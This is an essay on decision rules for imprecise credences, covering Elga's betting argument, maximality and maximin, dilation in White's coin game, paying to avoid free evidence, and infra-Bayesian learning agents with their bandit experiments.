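In 2001 Weirich discussed a series of bets that works like a Dutch book. If the probability of rain ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, Good's rule permits paying 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Someone who buys both is sure to lose 20 cents. Weirich responded to this case by advising people to judge new bets by their effect on net wealth.

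The advice changes nothing for an agent who values every dollar equally. At a probability of 0.4, the first ticket already has an expected loss of 20 cents. Buying the second makes that loss certain but no larger, so Good's rule still permits the purchase.

Counting risk as part of the outcome makes more difference. Suppose the 10–80% agent in Elga's case dislikes holding an uncertain bet as much as losing $8. After taking Bet A, she can expect at most $12.50 − $8, or $4.50, if she refuses Bet B, but she gets $5 for certain if she takes it. Every probability function in her set now favors taking it. If she refuses Bet A, she can expect at most $10 − $8, or $2. Good's rule therefore requires her to take both bets. If she disliked risk much less, the rule would again allow her to refuse both. This may describe many real people well, but it doesn't answer Elga's example, because his agent cares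 only about money.

### Cluelessness and AI risk

Permissive rules matter outside betting because they appear in arguments about how to help people far in the future. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers donors who care about all the consequences of their actions. The indirect effects of a donation may spread over centuries and outweigh the direct ones, and nobody has the evidence to predict them well. Mogensen combines imprecise credences about these effects with the maximality rule, which permits giving to either of two charities if some reasonable probability functions favor one and others favor the other. This conflicts with the confident rankings of causes common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

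Anthony DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness (2025) starts from a related problem. People who want to do the most good overall have never thought of many of the possible consequences of their actions, so they can't list them and give each a probability. Vasco Grilo, who posted the summary of Elga's paper in July 2026, observed there that this argument relies on imprecise probabilities. If Elga were right that rational credences are always sharp, that would undermine both arguments.

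Sahlin and Weirich's reply can't protect Mogensen's argument, because maximality is one of the rules Chandler shows to fail. For example, suppose the trustees of a foundation have a credence of 10% to 80% that governments will soon agree on strict limits on training AI models. One proposed grant would do 15 units of good if there is no agreement and 10 units of harm if there is. A second grant would do 10 units of harm if there is no agreement and 15 units of good if there is. If the trustees consider the grants one after the other, maximality allows them to reject both, although funding both would do 5 units of good whatever governments decide.

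The trustees could avoid this without changing their rule by voting once on all four combinations. Funding both grants is better than funding neither under every function, so maximality forbids rejecting both when the two options are compared directly. Chandler proves that neither maximality nor Good's rule ever permits an option that is worse than an available alternative however things turn out. He also points out that rationality can't require people to have the power to bind themselves in advance. If the trustees are free to reconsider the second grant later, they face Elga's case again. Few real decisions about AI offset each other this neatly, so the practical damage may be small, but the example gives people who use permissive rules a good reason to consider related decisions together.

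Switching to the maximin rule would answer Elga's argument, but it would also undo the conclusion that either choice is permissible. Suppose a donor is choosing between research on AI safety and a health charity, and her credal set contains two probability functions. Under the first, the research has an expected value of 300 and the charity 200. Under the second, the research has an expected value of −100, because it might speed up dangerous work, and the charity −50. Maximality permits either donation. Maximin requires her to choose the charity, because its lowest expected value is −50 and the research's is −100. In general, maximin ranks any two options whose lowest expected values differ, even when the functions rank them in opposite orders. A defender of cluelessness who wants to keep both options permissible therefore has to reject Elga's premise, as Bradley and Steele's approach would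 allow, or answer his objection to the planning and sequence proposals.

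## What the maximin rule costs, and what that means for AI agents

After Elga withdrew the claim in footnote 21, he still objected that the maximin rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. The philosopher Roger White's coin game shows how this can happen. White published it in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), before Sahlin and Weirich's paper appeared. He was arguing against imprecise credence in general, which he called "mushy" credence, whatever decision rule goes with it.

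### White's coin game

In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* (2012), Topey retells the game with two players. Jack knows whether some proposition *p* is true, and Mark has no idea. Jack takes a coin that Mark knows to be fair and paints it so that Mark can't tell heads from tails. He writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, and tells Mark that the true one is on the heads side. Then he tosses the coin, and Mark sees it land with "p" up.

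Before the toss, Mark's credence in heads is exactly 1/2 and his credence in *p* runs from 0 to 1. Now he knows that the coin landed heads if and only if *p* is true, so his credences in the two must be the same, and at least one has to change.

The standard way to update a credal set is to update each function in it separately, by ordinary conditional probability. Take a function that gives *p* the probability *x* and treats the toss as independent of *p*. There are two ways for "p" to land face up. Either *p* is true and the coin lands heads, with probability *x*/2, or *p* is false and it lands tails, with probability (1 − *x*)/2. These add up to 1/2, so

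P(heads | "p" faces up) = (*x*/2) ÷ (1/2) = *x*.

Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, Mark's credence in heads widens from 1/2 to the whole range. If "not p" had landed face up, each function would have moved to 1 − *x* instead, which also covers the whole range. This widening is called dilation, and Mark can predict it before the toss.

White thinks this is absurd. He appeals to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which is roughly that if you know what credence you will rationally have once you learn more, you should have it already. Mark would then need a credence of 0 to 1 in heads before the toss, even though he knows the coin is fair. White avoids this by denying that Mark's credence in *p* was imprecise to begin with.

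The philosopher James Joyce accepts dilation, which he calls "entirely unavoidable" if credences can be imprecise. He replies that Mark doesn't end up in the same state either way. If Mark sees "p", the functions that gave *p* a high probability come to give heads a high probability, and if he sees "not p", those same functions come to give tails a high probability. Topey answers that such differences don't normally matter. Suppose Mark has a credence of 0.3 that Amanda came to his party. Tomorrow he will learn either that she came if and only if Becky did, or that she came if and only if Carl did, and in both cases his credence that Amanda came will become 0.5. The two later states differ, but he should still move to 0.5 now.

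I think Joyce has the better of this, because the party example has no counterpart to what happens inside Mark's credal set.

For every function in that set, the credence in heads will move to *x* or to 1 − *x*, with equal chances, and these average 1/2. Each function's expected future credence in heads therefore equals its current one, so each satisfies Reflection by itself. Only the range as a whole changes predictably. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern note that Reflection can be extended to credal sets in several ways, only some of which conflict with dilation. They also show that a similar loss of opinion can affect people who have no numerical credences and only judge some things at least as likely as others, so giving up imprecise numbers would not be enough to avoid it.

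### Paying not to look

Dilation does more harm when money is at stake. Suppose Mark is offered a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If he hasn't seen the coin, the bet's expected gain is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1, or $0.50, under every function, and he accepts. Once he has seen either side, the expected gain ranges from −$1 to $2 across the functions, so under the maximin rule he refuses.

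If Mark thinks ahead, he knows that he will refuse the bet and gain nothing if he looks at the coin, but will accept it and expect to gain $0.50 if he doesn't. So he should pay any price below $0.50 to keep the coin covered. He pays because of the same foresight that saves the maximin rule in the two-bets case.

An agent with sharp credences never has to do this. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower such an agent's expected utility. Evidence is free in this sense if getting it costs nothing and leaves the options and the value of their outcomes unchanged. (Hearing who the murderer is before reading a detective novel doesn't count, because it spoils the book.) Write *f*(*j*, *k*) for what act *j* contributes to expected utility in the cases where the evidence turns out to be *k*. Then

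Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each piece of evidence. On the right, she picks the same act for all of them, which she could also have done after learning.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain why this proof doesn't carry over to credal sets. They compare the set to a committee whose members share goals but disagree about the probabilities. In Mark's case, a member who is certain of *p* would like to look, accept the bet if "p" shows and refuse it otherwise. That member values this plan at $1, twice as much as betting blind. A member who is certain that *p* is false would also like to look, but would refuse the bet if "p" shows and accept it otherwise. But neither member controls the later decision. Under the maximin rule the committee refuses the bet whichever side shows, so every member agrees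 that it is better not to look.

Sahlin and Weirich illustrate this kind of foresight with Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows that the sirens' song will make him jump overboard. The comparison reflects poorly on the maximin rule, because Mark is protecting himself against a later self who has more evidence and follows the same rule, whereas Odysseus is protecting himself against madness.

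Bradley and Steele conclude that we can't reasonably expect a rule for imprecise credences to always forbid paying to avoid free evidence. They expect only that it never *require* this. Permissive rules meet that weaker standard and maximin doesn't, the opposite of the result in the two-bets case.

### The independence axiom

Mark's refusal to look is connected to a more general feature of the rule. Under the independence axiom of classical decision theory, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when each is mixed with the same third option at the same odds. For example, if you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer a coin toss between tea and juice to one between coffee and juice.

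Elga's bets show how maximin violates this. With a credence in *H* of 10% to 80%, the agent prefers no bet to either bet alone. If a fair coin decides which bet she gets, she has an even chance of losing $10 or winning $15, whether or not *H* is true. That is an expected gain of $2.50, so she prefers the toss to no bet.

Under the independence axiom, she couldn't. She prefers getting nothing to taking Bet A, so she should prefer an even chance of getting nothing or Bet B to an even chance of Bet A or Bet B. She also prefers getting nothing to taking Bet B, so she should prefer getting nothing to an even chance of getting nothing or Bet B. She should therefore prefer getting nothing to the toss, which gives her an even chance of Bet A or Bet B.

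This violation again leads her to pay for ignorance. Suppose she can accept or refuse her bet either before or after she sees the coin. Accepting is worth $2.50 to her before she sees it, but afterwards she would refuse whichever bet she got. She would therefore pay up to $2.50 to have to decide before seeing the coin, even though seeing it would give her no information about *H*.

According to Elga, Sahlin and Weirich acknowledged in their manuscript that the maximin rule violates classical axioms, and cited a 1988 result by Seidenfeld. To Elga's knowledge, Seidenfeld was also the first to show that the rule can require paying to avoid information, in a 2004 paper comparing it with a permissive rule. Bradley and Steele use Seidenfeld's earlier work to show that the two problems are linked. Whenever mixing in a third option reverses an agent's preference, and the agent looks ahead, one can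 construct a case in which she pays to avoid evidence. A defender of maximin who finds this unacceptable has to change something else, such as how the agent updates.

### Infra-Bayesian updating

AI safety researchers have tried such a change. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that choose by worst-case expected value over sets of probability functions.

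Their reason for using sets was different from the ones in the toothpaste and Miss Julie examples. A standard Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything it might observe, and the usual guarantees hold only if the true hypothesis is on the list. This condition is hard to meet when the world contains other agents as complex as the learner. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, and then at least one of them is wrong about the other. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can avoid this problem by describing only part of the world, and the agent assumes the worst about the rest.

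Unlike a standard updater, the agent keeps a record of the possibilities that an observation has ruled out. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) represent each member of the set as a pair (*λμ*, *b*), where *μ* is a probability function, *λ* is a weight and *b* is a fixed amount of value. Under this pair, a payoff *f* has the value *λE*<sub>μ</sub>[*f*] + *b*. When the agent observes something, she keeps the part of *μ* that fits the observation and adds to *b* the expected payoff of the part that doesn't. She then rescales, which doesn't affect her choice.

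We can work this out for White's coin. Suppose Mark plans to look at the coin and then accept the bet whichever side shows, and he sees "p". Before rescaling, the two extreme functions in his set give these values.

| Probability of *p* | From accepting now | Carried over from "not p" | Total if he accepts | Total if he refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1.00 | −$0.50 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
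| 0 | −$0.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

His lowest total is $0.50 if he accepts and −$0.50 if he refuses, so he accepts, as he planned. The bet he would have taken on the other side offsets the one he is now offered, much as Bet A and Bet B offset each other. Looking no longer costs him anything, so he has no reason to pay to avoid it.

The same holds for any agent who is sure to carry out the plan that looked best at the start. Free evidence only adds to her available plans, since she can always plan to ignore it, so it can't lower the value of her best plan. In that sense, the new update rule does stop agents from refusing free information.

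But it has a drawback, which Galanis (2019) states in general terms in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*. Agents who are sensitive to ambiguity must give up either dynamic consistency, which means sticking to what they planned to do on learning something, or consequentialism, which means choosing based only on what can still happen. The ordinary maximin agent gives up dynamic consistency, and the infra-Bayesian agent gives up consequentialism.

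Suppose someone who never saw a coin is simply offered a bet that wins $2 if *p* is true and loses $1 if it is false. This person and Mark both have a credence of 0 to 1 in *p* and can win or lose the same amounts in the same circumstances, yet Mark accepts and the other person refuses. The only difference is what Mark would have done if the coin had landed the other way up. Elga used the example of Sally to reject this kind of difference. Sahlin and Weirich's reply was strong because the maximin rule passed that test, but an agent who updates in the infra-Bayesian way would no longer pass it in general. A designer who cares mainly about how well an agent's whole plan works may still prefer infra-Bayesian updating, but it is less useful for answering Elga on his own terms.

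### How cautious the rule is

Some critics of maximin object to its worst-case standard, which changing the update rule leaves in place. They argue that maximin doesn't provide the caution it seems to. One of them makes the point with a game of boxes and drawers, which works with the following amounts. The agent faces one of two boxes, has a credence ranging from 0 to 1 that it is the first, and must open one drawer.

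| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 | $2 for certain |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,400 | $10 for certain |

Drawer A has an expected gain of $3 in the first box and $4 in the second. Its minimum expected gain is higher than drawer B's, so the maximin agent opens drawer A and loses $1,000 ninety-nine times out of a hundred. Someone who gave the boxes equal probabilities would expect $3.50 from drawer A and $6 from drawer B, and would take the safe money in drawer B.

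Anyone who values every dollar equally and knows that she faces the first box would also take the $1,000 gamble, so recommending it isn't really a flaw in maximin. Someone who dreads large losses should have utilities that reflect this. Maximin's peculiarity is that the second box, where drawer B is $6 better, has no influence on the choice. Gärdenfors and Sahlin designed the rule to guard against unreliable probabilities, and it recommends ordinary gambles as readily as any other rule.

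The rule can also make an agent extremely cautious. If her credence that a player won a finished match ranges from 0 to 1, she will refuse to risk $1 to win $1 billion by betting on either player. If the range instead starts at one in a million, her lowest expected gain from betting on the first player is about $999, and she accepts. Her decisions can therefore depend heavily on the endpoints of the range, which the designer of an AI agent has to choose.

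Aryal and colleagues measured the effect of this caution in a simple game. They describe their program as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for problems in which the same choice recurs. The agent chooses between two arms, like those of a slot machine, one of which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better but none to whether the world is risky, so it plans for the worst case.

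The authors compared the maximin rule with Bayesian agents by regret, which is how much less expected reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy for its world. The figures below are medians. The Bayesian agent always chooses the arm that currently looks best to it.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
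| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well in the risky worlds as a Bayesian who knows how common they are, and far better than one who is badly wrong about this. In the mostly safe worlds, its regret is high. Choosing the worse arm there adds 0.4 per round, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing it 99 times. The agent apparently learns which arm gives the higher reward and then avoids it in case it is the trap. This also keeps it from gathering evidence that the world is safe, although each try would be dangerous in a risky world.

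The comparison also makes the infra-Bayesian agent look somewhat better than it should, because the badly mistaken Bayesian is an extreme case. The regret figures imply that the trap goes off about once in a hundred pulls. At that rate, an agent who knows which arm is better gets an expected reward of 0.7 − 10*r* from it, where *r* is the probability that the world is risky, and 0.3 from the other. The agent should then avoid the better arm whenever *r* is above 4%. A Bayesian designer who was unsure about the risk and set *r* at 10%, say, would get most of the same protection, and the designer's agent could still change its mind if it had evidence that the world was safe.

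Worst-case agents can learn in other settings. Kosoy studied a broad class of these settings in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), and Kosoy and Pathak ask how much computation the learning takes. In their game, the true hypothesis allows a set of probability functions for each arm, and an adversary picks one from that set every round. They compare the learner with an agent who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's next pick, and who therefore chooses the arm with the highest guaranteed expected reward. For one class of hypotheses, defined by linear equations, they give a polynomial-time algorithm whose total shortfall over *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T*, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. Several slight generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case of them in polynomial time unless P = NP.

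The authors present this as a small step toward AI alignment, since an agent in the real world can't expect its hypotheses to contain the whole truth. Their guarantee covers only what the true hypothesis secures in the worst case. If the world is more favorable than that, the learner may never take advantage of it.
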